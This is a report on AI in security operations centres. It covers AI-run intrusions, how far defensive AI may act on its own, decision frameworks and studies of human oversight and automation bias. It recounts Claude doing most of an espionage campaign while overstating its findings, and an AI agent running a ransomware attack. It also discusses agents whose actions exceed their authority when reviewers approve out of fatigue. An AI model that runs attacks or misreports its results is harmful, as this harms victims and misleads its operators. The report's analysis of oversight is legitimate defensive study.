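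AI is also finding software flaws faster than people can fix them. By mid-November, security databases had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that share has held steady, so the number they exploit has also doubled. VulnCheck also reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws its AI had found and counted 217 that had been fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

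This backlog creates work mainly for programmers and for the staff who install updates. Senior responders become involved when an attacker uses a flaw before anyone fixes it. AI could also reduce responders' work, because attackers can no longer use a flaw that defenders have found and fixed. If AI becomes as good at writing and testing fixes as it is at finding flaws, software in the mid-2030s could be much harder to attack than it is today.

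Organisations also have to defend their own AI systems, which hold passwords, read outside documents and act on employees' behalf. According to The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), alerts related to AI use rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 5.8% of them were genuine security risks. At those rates, a SOC that had 100 such alerts in February would have had about 785 in June, around 45 of them genuine. AI can do most of the sorting, but security architects have to decide what each AI agent may access, and no responder has ten years' experience of intrusions through these agents.

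### A skill that organisations rarely need

Demand for oversight may not fall as fast as demand for labour. Each of the 200 companies in the example needs a senior responder for two weeks every two years, or about 2% of one person's working time, but when an intrusion happens it needs that person immediately and full-time. If AI handles nine out of ten intrusions without help, each company's need falls to two weeks every twenty years, but the remaining intrusion is probably unusually difficult.

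An employer who looks at hours worked will see little reason to pay for a senior responder who seldom intervenes. The need for oversight can therefore exceed the number of jobs that employers offer, and the shortage would not appear in job advertisements. These responders may also lose their skill from lack of practice, so the number of qualified people is a poor guide to oversight capacity.

Defenders would need fewer senior responders if AI became more reliable than they are, even in unfamiliar situations, and if something other than people could replace it when it failed. A second defensive system with different software, data and suppliers might do this. Human responders make mistakes too, so Shoard sets the bar too high in arguing that full automation is impossible because it would require flawless accuracy. It is better to compare the damage that AI does on its own with the damage that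 people could prevent by intervening, allowing for the cases where they intervene wrongly.

Overseeing the work would also take fewer people than doing it does now. One senior could review an AI's important decisions, such as whether to reset the main administrator password, across dozens of ordinary intrusions. That person would have to be at least as capable as today's seniors, because the easy cases would no longer reach them.

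### The next three years and the next ten

Until about the end of 2029, demand for senior responders will probably stay level or rise. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes research by the security company Flashpoint, which found that only 25% of security teams have actively deployed AI. Many teams are worried about the harm that agents could do. Gartner also forecasts modest savings. In March 2025, Shoard predicted that a quarter of common SOC tasks would become 50% more cost-efficient by 2027. If those tasks make up a quarter of a SOC's costs, the total saving is about a tenth. Meanwhile, attacks and newly discovered flaws are already increasing. The main risk to this forecast is that the newest AI models may already be much better at handling whole incidents than the ones researchers have tested, and that employers may adopt them faster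 than they adopted earlier tools.

Within ten years, AI will more likely than not be able to do most of the technical work of investigation, hunting and containment. Its weaknesses in the 2026 tests, such as incomplete searches and unfinished repairs, look fixable with better models and software. Most organisations would then need fewer seniors of their own, and a shortage in the usual sense of unfilled jobs would become unlikely. Organisations could still need as many seniors if attackers with the same AI keep producing intrusions that defensive systems cannot handle, or if regulators and insurers require people to remain in charge.

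A shortage is therefore most likely between about 2029 and the mid-2030s, when the smaller junior cohorts of recent years should have reached senior level but AI may not yet be able to replace the missing people. Even then, the cut in junior hiring so far will probably reduce the number of seniors by only a few per cent. Whether employers notice will depend mostly on how quickly demand grows in the meantime.

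## How much do defensive AI systems do without asking, and how fast are the attacks?

Organisations that use defensive AI mostly seem to let it sort alerts, and sometimes isolate a computer, without asking, while a person still approves anything that could stop the business. Faster attacks leave less time for that approval. In a typical intrusion a person still has time to approve containment if the AI has already gathered the evidence and the person is awake and at a desk. In the fastest intrusions nobody has time, and an AI acting alone would probably be too late as well.

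### Attacks that AI has largely run

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second.

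People chose the targets and approved moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, using stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. At those rates, one operator could in principle supervise about twenty such intrusions at once, if they didn't all need a decision at the same moment.

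Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its account covers only activity on its own models, and the company has a commercial interest in advising defenders to use more AI.

The second well-documented case is a ransomware operation. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how an AI agent entered a server exposed to the internet, collected passwords, moved to a company's production database and encrypted 1,342 configuration records. Clark works for Sysdig, which sells cloud security software. His best evidence that an AI was in control is how quickly it recovered from mistakes. At one point the agent created an account for itself and failed to log in. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible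 explanations, and 31 seconds after the failure it sent a fix for the actual fault, after which the next login worked. Clark also counted more than 600 pieces of code in the operation, many with comments explaining their purpose, which human attackers rarely write.

The agent also displayed the encryption key once without saving it, and nobody corrected the mistake, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The payment address in the ransom note matches a standard example in Bitcoin's documentation, which the model may have reproduced from its training data. A criminal who depends on ransoms would want to prevent both errors, since victims have no reason to pay someone who cannot restore their files. But the attack did at least as much damage to this victim as a competent one would have.

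HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* disputes some headlines' description of this attack as having no human involvement. According to Silicon Canals, a person set up the operation, chose the target, and provided the servers and login details. That would explain the database password, whose origin Clark could not trace. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* reports a more mixed case from November 2026, a ransomware attack in which some parts show a person at the keyboard and others show an AI agent. Bitdefender, the security company Baciu works for, had not investigated such a combination before.

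Responders to the mid-2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct 17,000 events. A person who spent ten seconds on each event would need about 47 hours.

Until recently these were isolated cases. In September, the UK's NCSC warned of more AI-enabled attacks, but observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record number of software fixes. By late November the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September, with reports from several sectors (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers mostly combine cheap AI models with software that security testers built for legitimate work. This software searches exhaustively and learns from failures. So far it has exploited only familiar weaknesses, and defenders can easily detect it because it is noisy, though the NCSC warns that later versions may be stealthier.

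On 1 December the NCSC reported "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest test network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Nobody had planted a flaw in that network. The NCSC now wants organisations to install security fixes within hours.

Surveys of security staff are a poorer guide to the trend, because respondents usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote a malicious email. Darktrace, which sells AI defences, found in its *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) that 87% of more than 1,500 professionals reported seeing more AI-driven threats, months before the NCSC noticed a marked rise.

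### A timeline in minutes

Security companies measure how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike, which sells defensive software, put the average for criminal intrusions at 48 minutes in 2024 and about half an hour in 2025. The fastest took less than a minute in both years. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected, and most of the intruders were presumably people, perhaps with some help from AI. An AI attacker that corrects its mistakes in half a minute could well be faster than the average, though it may waste time on dead ends.

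The table below uses the food wholesaler's night shift as an example again, with invented times. An intruder enters the accounts computer at minute 0, and the security software raises an alert at minute 2.

| Event | Person investigates, senior approves | AI investigates, analyst approves | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation starts | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence is ready | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Approver starts reading | 20 | 7 | – |
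| Decision | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Computer isolated | 31 | 11 | 5 |

In the first arrangement, the analyst finishes another alert, investigates for eight minutes and calls the senior responder, who wakes up, asks questions and decides. The company isolates the computer at minute 31, which is one minute too late if the intruder spreads after half an hour and 21 minutes too late if the intruder spreads after ten. An attacking AI that needs half a minute for each attempt could make about forty attempts in those 21 minutes.

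Having an AI investigate and letting the analyst on shift approve isolation saves 20 minutes, and removing the approval saves only six more. The analyst's three minutes of reading is near the low end of the two to ten minutes that the operators in Anthropic's first example took to review an AI's findings. If the analyst needed ten minutes, the company would isolate the computer at minute 18, which would still be faster than the average intruder.

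Six minutes matter much more when many alerts arrive together. If an AI attacker reaches 20 computers at once and the analyst spends three minutes on each, the last approval comes an hour after the analyst starts. The analyst could approve all 20 together, but that would hardly count as a review.

An intruder who spreads within a minute beats all three arrangements, because even the AI acting alone doesn't isolate the computer until minute 5. Faster detection would help, but preparation helps more. The wholesaler's security architect had already limited the connections between the offices and the warehouse, which protected the company before anyone knew about the attack. The NCSC likewise says that established security practices would prevent nearly everything it has seen from AI-run attacks.

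### What defensive AI may do alone

Many organisations lack written rules for defensive AI. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a SANS survey in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy. Neither figure shows how many organisations let an AI isolate a machine, which would be a much better measure of autonomy.

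Vendors give a rough picture of how much these tools do without asking. Sublime Security's *Introducing a new framework for evaluating autonomy in security AI* argues that most products sold as "autonomous" still need a human in the loop. According to D3 Security's *Security Operations Glossary*, customers often reach broad autonomy quickly on common, well-understood alerts but keep stricter approval for destructive actions. D3's own product, Morpheus AI, has four autonomy settings and decides whether a command needs approval based on its risk. Both companies would gain if buyers thought autonomy was easy to control, but Sublime's claim is somewhat more credible because it is less flattering to the industry.

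The four actions that organisations most often consider automating carry quite different risks:

- **Closing alerts** looks safe because it changes nothing on the network. But a wrongly closed alert leaves an intruder undisturbed, and nobody complains about it. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and one of them is a real attack, which is roughly the proportion that one large SOC measured. An AI that wrongly closes a tenth of real attacks would miss one every ten days.
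- **Isolating a machine** interrupts someone's work, so people usually notice a mistake quickly and can reverse it. Microsoft's Defender products have been able to cut off a device automatically since 2023. The cost depends almost entirely on the machine.
- **Disabling an account** is also easy to reverse, but an account may belong to a program rather than a person, and other systems may stop without it. Defender can disable accounts automatically too. Boboila and colleagues kept one such step, resetting the main administrator password, for people.
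- **Changing rules**, such as those of a firewall, can break a business function that nobody connected with the rule. The effects may also take days to appear, for instance when a monthly payment run fails.

The British government has the most ambitious plan. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a national programme to build AI agents for detection, analysis and response. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that these agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC imagines attacking and defending agents working together, without necessarily needing people to intervene. Fixing weaknesses means changing live systems, so Cyber Shield would have to automate the kind of action that organisations currently restrict most tightly.

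### The dispute over autonomy

NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, is one of the strongest warnings against moving quickly. It argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the reasoning. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because an attempt to break in either works or fails, while defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a bad software fix can take down remote access for the whole company.

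Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. He says a defensive mistake that takes down the company's systems would look much like a successful attack to some board members. He advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging the risk of any automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He considers making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy an unsolved research problem, and advises organisations to improve their ordinary security instead of waiting for it.

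Aubley (2026) says in *Autonomous AI Defense* that it is time to take AI "off the leash" so that defenders can detect and repair damage at machine speed. Aubley runs Sevii, which sells autonomous defence software. Ferguson (2026) is more cautious in *Assume Autonomy*, urging security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before machine-speed decisions outpace human control. Ferguson works for Forescout, which sells network security tools. Sublime sells AI for email security but says that no AI should have full autonomy at the outset, so a commercial interest doesn't determine a company's position on autonomy.

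Chismon is right that defensive mistakes are costly, but waiting is costly too, and the balance differs between actions. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected intrusion is real. Let *C* be the cost of acting wrongly, and *V* the damage that acting immediately prevents compared with waiting for approval. Acting without approval is worthwhile if

p × V > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + V).

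Suppose waiting six minutes adds ten percentage points to the chance that ransomware causes $1 million of damage, so *V* is $100,000. Wrongly isolating an office computer costs the wholesaler perhaps $500 in lost work, so an AI should isolate the computer without asking if the chance of a real intrusion is above about 0.5%. Wrongly isolating the warehouse server just before the lorries load might cost $60,000, which would raise the threshold to about 38%.

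This supports quite a lot of autonomy for actions that cause little disruption, but only after the AI has investigated the alert. If only 0.01% of alerts are real, an AI that isolated a computer after every alert would do far more harm than good. The formula also assumes that the human reviewer always decides correctly. If reviewers approve most of what the AI proposes, waiting for them achieves less and the thresholds fall. On the other hand, an attacker who learns what makes the AI isolate machines could deliberately trigger isolations to cause an outage.

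The board members in Chismon's example also underestimate the difference between the two kinds of outage. An analyst can reconnect a wrongly isolated machine in minutes, but recovery from an attack now often takes weeks or months. Chismon's argument is strongest for firewall rules, software fixes and servers that the whole business depends on, and weakest for ordinary office computers.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

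Lenny Zeltser, a security leader known for a widely used malware analysis toolkit, published a method in August 2026 for making these decisions one at a time. The Security Autonomy Matrix is a table with a row for each security workflow in which an AI's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. It also has rows for workflows in which a person still approves everything and for those where the organisation is only considering AI. The security team's leader fills in each row as follows.

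1. **Separate the kinds of action.** A shorter version that SANS published lists five: read, write, send, spend and delete. An AI that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may destroy a legitimate message for good.
2. **Choose a level of autonomy for each kind.** At *Manual*, a person does all the work. At *Advisory*, the AI recommends and a person acts. At *Supervised*, the AI acts once a person has approved, which puts a human in the loop. At *Conditional*, the AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions, so the human is on the loop. At *Independent*, the AI acts and a person audits it afterwards. Zeltser adapted the levels from those for self-driving cars, and regards the step from Supervised to Conditional as the biggest.
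3. **Name the accountable person**, who answers for what the AI does.
4. **Set the gate**, the point at which a person approves, overrides or reverses the action.
5. **Record the residual risk**, meaning the harm that remains possible and the safeguard that limits it.
6. **Set the re-evaluation trigger**, the events that reopen the decision, and a date when the permission expires.

The rule behind the second and fourth steps is that people should approve in advance any action they could not undo before the damage spreads. An organisation can therefore often give an AI more autonomy by making its actions easier to reverse. If the phishing AI quarantines messages instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore any removed by mistake, and the AI can handle routine removals alone. The organisation then enforces the row through its tools' permission settings, or by manual checks where the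 tools can't do it.

The wholesaler's row for containing intrusions might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Containing suspected intrusions, day and night |
| Autonomy | Read logs: Independent. Isolate an office computer: Conditional, at most five an hour. Disable an ordinary employee's account: Conditional, same limit. Isolate a server, disable an administrator's account or change a firewall rule: Supervised. Alert the on-call responder: Independent. Hire an outside response firm: Advisory. Delete anything: Manual |
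| Accountable person | Head of the SOC |
| Gate | The analyst on shift can reverse any isolation or switch the AI off. The senior responder approves Supervised actions, after consulting the operations director if they affect the warehouse |
| Residual risk | The AI isolates healthy computers; the hourly limit contains the damage. An intruder spreads from a server while approval is pending; the separate warehouse network limits how far |
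| Re-evaluation trigger | Two wrong isolations in a quarter, a new AI model, or a serious incident. Expires on 31 March 2027 |

The off switch follows the NCSC's general advice on AI agents from August 2026, which, as CIR Magazine reported, includes an emergency shutdown safeguard.

Under this row, the AI would isolate the accounts computer on its own within minutes of the first alert. When it found that the intruder had used an administrator's account on a file server, it would have to wake the senior responder before acting on the account or the server. This roughly matches the break-even calculation, which recommends taking the cheap action immediately and delaying the expensive one. However, this arrangement leaves the company most exposed on its servers, where the ransomware would do the most damage.

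Isolating a laptop and isolating the warehouse server both count as writing, but they need different levels, so the type of machine matters as much as the type of action. The hourly limit protects the company if the AI malfunctions, but an attack on fifty computers would exhaust it within minutes. One solution is to let the senior responder raise the limit once, after declaring an incident, instead of approving fifty actions separately.

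Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. The analyst can reconnect an isolated computer in a minute, but can't undo the warning that isolating it gave the intruder. The row may therefore need to restrict automatic isolation to cases where speed clearly matters more than secrecy.

Zeltser wants an AI to earn more autonomy through its track record, which suits large organisations better than small ones. The wholesaler would need about 300 correct isolations in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred of the AI's isolations are wrong. At two a week, that would take almost three years. Few models stay in use that long, and a significant change to the model is a reason to reconsider the autonomy the AI earned under the old version. A small company would have to rely on records from the vendor's other customers, whose networks may differ from its own.

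## What does it take to supervise and correct a defensive AI?

Under the wholesaler's rules for defensive AI, the analyst on shift can reverse an isolation, and the senior responder approves the riskier actions. Both safeguards fail if nobody notices that the AI is wrong. In the best experiment so far on security analysts, AI advice made little difference to how often they accepted false alarms. But when the AI had judged an attack harmless, analysts missed the attack nearly three times as often as those working without AI. Noticing such mistakes takes investigative skill and a good way of choosing which verdicts to check, so extra reviewers with neither would add little.

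### Five steps to correct a wrong verdict

Suppose the wholesaler's AI handles the 2:10 alert alone. It finds that the computer's owner opened an emailed invoice, isolates the computer and closes the case as an ordinary infection. It misses the login to the file server from the account of an administrator who is on holiday. To correct the mistake, somebody has to choose this case for review, see the right evidence, recognise the error, reverse the decision and fix what caused the error.

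Choosing which case to check takes some knowledge of what intruders want. An experienced analyst might check every closed alert from the accounts department, because criminals target computers that handle payments. A newcomer would more likely start with the highest severity scores, and this alert scored low. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded analysts fall back on severity scores and on rules that silence whole categories of alert, which leaves blind spots that skilled attackers can exploit.

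The reviewer then needs to see evidence that the AI did not use. The AI's summary describes the invoice, but the login is in the file server's records. Someone who reads only the summary can judge whether the conclusion follows from the facts it lists, but not whether a fact is missing. In a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents cited in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Reviewers learn which other records to open mostly by investigating similar cases.

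Recognising the error takes knowledge of the organisation as well as of attacks. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC staff at 17 organisations. One manager described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, since large encrypted transfers at night often look like theft. A newcomer who didn't know the backup schedule could easily make the same mistake. A long-serving IT employee would recognise the backups, but might not think to check whether an intruder had hidden a theft among them.

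Reversing an action is often the easiest step. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account hardly matters, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. A wrongly closed alert is much harder to correct, because reopening it starts an investigation several hours late, and the investigator has to work out how far the intruder has got in the meantime. The newcomer who can reconnect the accounts computer cannot do that investigation.

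To fix the cause, the team has to find out why the AI went wrong. It may have lacked access to the file server's records or the holiday calendar. A newcomer might instead write a rule about this one administrator, which would not help with the next stolen account. About half of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed blamed unreliable output on missing context, and some said their own SOCs could not give the models the right data.

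The team cannot do any of this if it never learns of the mistake. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that doctors often get no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right, so they cannot tell whether the advice they followed was good. Analysts probably get even less feedback, because an intruder the AI missed tries to stay hidden, while a misdiagnosed patient may come back.

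### How many errors 300 reviews can catch

Suppose an AI gives 10,000 verdicts a day, 0.5% of them (50) are wrong, and staff have time to review 300. If they pick at random, they review 3% of the verdicts and see an average of 1.5 errors a day. If they choose well enough to include half of the errors, the 300 contain 25. A reviewer who spots 80% of those errors catches 20, and one who spots 40% catches 10.

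In this example, choosing the right verdicts to review matters more than the reviewer's skill at spotting errors. The weaker reviewer catches 10 errors among well-chosen verdicts, while the stronger one catches about one among random verdicts. Hiring more staff to review random verdicts instead would be expensive. To reach 25 errors, they would have to review 5,000 verdicts, which at three minutes each takes 250 hours a day instead of 15.

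Reviewers also overturn correct verdicts. If the stronger reviewer overturns 5% of them, a random 300 verdicts would produce about 15 wrong objections and one or two correct ones, and colleagues would soon stop listening. The well-chosen 300 would produce about 14 wrong objections and 20 correct ones.

Choosing which of the AI's verdicts to review is difficult. The simplest method is to review those the AI is least confident in, but this misses errors it makes confidently. An experienced analyst can add other criteria, such as reviewing any closed alert that involves an administrator's account, a backup server or a kind of activity the AI has not met before. Setting these criteria might take a senior responder a few hours a month, and it would improve the reviews that less experienced people do.

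An error count also doesn't show how much the errors differ. Of the 500 errors the AI makes in ten days, perhaps one is a missed attack and the rest are false alarms. Random review would reach a missed attack about once in eleven months. Review that included half of the missed attacks would reach one every 20 days, and the stronger reviewer would catch one every 25 days. A review the next morning would still be too late for most ransomware, but it is more useful against spies, who may stay in a network for months.

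Some random review is still worth keeping because it shows how often the AI is wrong. Staff who check 50 random verdicts a day see about 1,500 a month, enough to notice if the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. Published research gives little guidance on error rates. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies, more than twenty of which named fabrication as a concern. It found only one system for investigating public sources whose developers had measured how often it made things up. That system's rate was 4% under favourable conditions.

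### Why reviewing every flagged alert may not be best

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, model a SOC whose analysts can review only some of its alerts. Three simulated detectors watch the network, the computers and the industrial equipment, with AI improving each one, and together they flag 98.4% of attacks. Analysts review some of the flagged alerts and dismiss those they consider harmless. The system acts automatically on the rest. The share of attacks that the SOC acts on is

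D = P × (r × h + 1 − r)

- P is the share of attacks that the detectors flag, 0.984.
- r is the share of flagged alerts that analysts review.
- h is the share of real attacks that an analyst recognises, 0.90.

The same formula gives the share of harmless events that the SOC acts on, with 0.143 in place of P and 0.05 in place of h. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that 2% of events are attacks, so 100,000 events include 2,000 attacks. The table restates their results for 100,000 events, with rounded numbers.

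| Flagged alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,970 | 14,000 |
| 12% | 1,940 | 12,400 |
| 25% | 1,920 | 10,700 |
| All | 1,770 | 700 |

Full review nearly eliminates false alarms but loses about 200 attacks, because analysts wrongly dismiss a tenth of the real ones. In this model, reviewers can only dismiss alerts, and nobody checks events the detectors did not flag, so human review can never add a detection. If analysts also checked closed or unflagged cases, more review could catch more attacks.

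The equations in Aljumaily and colleagues' paper imply that a SOC should review either everything or nothing, although the paper concludes that the best amount lies in between. Each extra review removes, on average, the same number of false alarms and causes the same number of missed attacks, so if one review is worthwhile, all of them are. Full review removes about 68 false alarms for each attack it causes the SOC to miss. Leaving aside analysts' pay, the SOC should therefore review everything if a missed attack costs less than 68 times as much as acting on a false alarm, and nothing if it costs more.

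For the wholesaler, a missed attack costs about 2,000 times as much as wrongly isolating an office computer, but only about 17 times as much as wrongly isolating the warehouse server. By this reasoning, a person should review only the server cases, as the wholesaler's rules already specify.

An intermediate amount of review could still be best under more realistic assumptions. The model picks alerts for review at random. If analysts started with the doubtful ones, the first reviews would remove many false alarms and lose few attacks, and later reviews would achieve less. The model also keeps analysts' accuracy at 90% however many alerts they handle, though they would probably do worse when tired. Automatic action always works in the model, which makes review look less useful than it is. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge all three simplifications, and they chose the numbers for illustration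 instead of measuring them in a real SOC.

### Security analysts with AI advice

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested how analysts respond when an AI is wrong. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the AI agent tested, and recruited 167 professional analysts from outside the company. Each judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, a control group of 52 worked without AI, and a third group saw the emails in the agent's order but not its verdicts.

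The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by attaching a false verdict and a plausible explanation. Each analyst's set included one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled an attack.

| | With the agent's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the attack that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Accepted the false alarm | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly judged ordinary harmless emails | 86% | 65% |

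The difference in false alarms is small enough to be due to chance, and analysts with the agent spent more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono reasonably concludes that they did not accept the agent's verdict without checking when it labeled an email malicious. They were much less careful when it labeled an email safe.

That carelessness was partly rational. Bono told the analysts that the agent was right 95% of the time when it called an email harmless, and one of the 20 emails it called harmless was in fact an attack. Analysts scored one point for recognising a harmless email and four for recognising an attack. Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 19 on those 20 emails, while analysts with the agent averaged about 18.5 and those without it about 15.7. The analysts without AI would have done best if a missed attack counted at least 14 times as much as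 a false alarm, and in a real SOC it often counts for much more than that.

Bono recommends that analysts not review the emails the agent calls harmless, which is how Microsoft's product already works. This saves a great deal of time, and an accurate agent would probably miss few attacks. But analysts who saw the agent's verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly called harmless, and under Bono's recommendation they would catch none. It might be better to have analysts check a small sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's verdict, since the control group caught 83%. They would also raise many false alarms, since the control group misjudged about a third of the harmless emails.

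These percentages are imprecise because each analyst saw only one false all-clear, and 46% is about 26 people. Bono also paid the analysts for both speed and accuracy, which encourages quick agreement, though many SOCs put similar pressure on their staff.

Better explanations may help reviewers disagree with the AI. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when the AI showed only its confidence and 71% when it gave a written reason. Accuracy rose to 78% when they could see what would have changed the AI's verdict, and to 82% with a confidence bar and an optional written reason, though the difference between these two was not significant. Novices tended to trust fluent written reasons too readily. The study is small, and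 results in real SOCs may be worse. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a working SOC where analysts made little use of a tool that explained its verdicts, and the tool did not make them more accurate.

### Novices, experts and automation bias

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work. Bono's analysts mostly made the second mistake. They could also have rejected good advice, a mistake that experienced people seem more prone to.

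In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier trials where an AI contradicted them, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of those trials.

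The cadets had studied AI and military decision-making, but they were also better at the task itself. In practice rounds they got 77% correct, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. Kahn and colleagues cannot say which difference protected the cadets from bad advice. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice.

Novices can even do better overall by trusting the AI more. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people without tutoring experience followed the AI more often than experienced tutors did, including when it was wrong, but were more accurate overall because the AI was right 80% of the time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites studies of radiologists in which experienced doctors were more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. In *Randomized Controlled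 Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), a Microsoft trial, the AI assistant improved accuracy by 57.1% for people with up to three years' experience and by 43.0% for the rest.

Expertise does not remove automation bias either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted judgements about the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more common.

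Some researchers find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had little stake, such as predicting whether a stranger would commit another crime. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that suited them. This is a good reason to discount laboratory results from casual participants, but it applies less to Bono's trial, where professional analysts did a familiar task for money and still missed far more attacks when the AI gave the all-clear.

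Years of experience may matter less than recent practice. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year in the job caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did, probably because juniors sort such emails every day. A senior responder who last triaged phishing emails five years ago may therefore be a poor choice to check an AI that triages them. A senior is probably still much better in cases like the wholesaler's closed alert, where the reviewer has to look for evidence the AI did not mention, but no experiment has yet compared novices and seniors on that kind of supervision.

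### Approvals by habit

Approving actions in advance also becomes routine. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents to write software and surveyed 115 more. How closely these users checked an agent's requests depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was and how rushed they felt. The researchers warn toolmakers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as permission to stop asking.

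They also cite an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote rules in advance. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Written rules stopped fewer of these actions than either of the other methods. This is a warning for schemes like the Security Autonomy Matrix, which depend on prewritten rules. The head of a SOC would presumably write better rules than a volunteer, but would face more complicated actions.

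*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider approval fatigue a central weakness of asking people to confirm each action. Microsoft favours sending reviewers only the uncertain or high-impact actions. Anthropic found that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than other users did, but also interrupted them more often. This suggests that people supervise better when they watch for trouble than when they have to approve each action. It might also mean that experienced users give agents longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt.

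Managers may not notice when reviewers have started approving requests out of habit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI activity that outgrows people's ability to check it, and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. Approval rates are little help in detecting it, since a team that approves 99% of requests may have an excellent AI or inattentive reviewers. A SOC could tell the difference by planting known errors among the requests, much as Bono did. Attackers may also try to mislead the defensive AI, so reviewers cannot assume that its mistakes are accidental.

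### Who checks, and who answers for mistakes

Security staff report spending more time on this kind of checking. Respondents to the May survey spent extra time reviewing AI output, and ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026) reports that 65% spent more time than a year earlier deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations. About a third did less hands-on work and about a third did more, so the checking has not simply replaced investigation.

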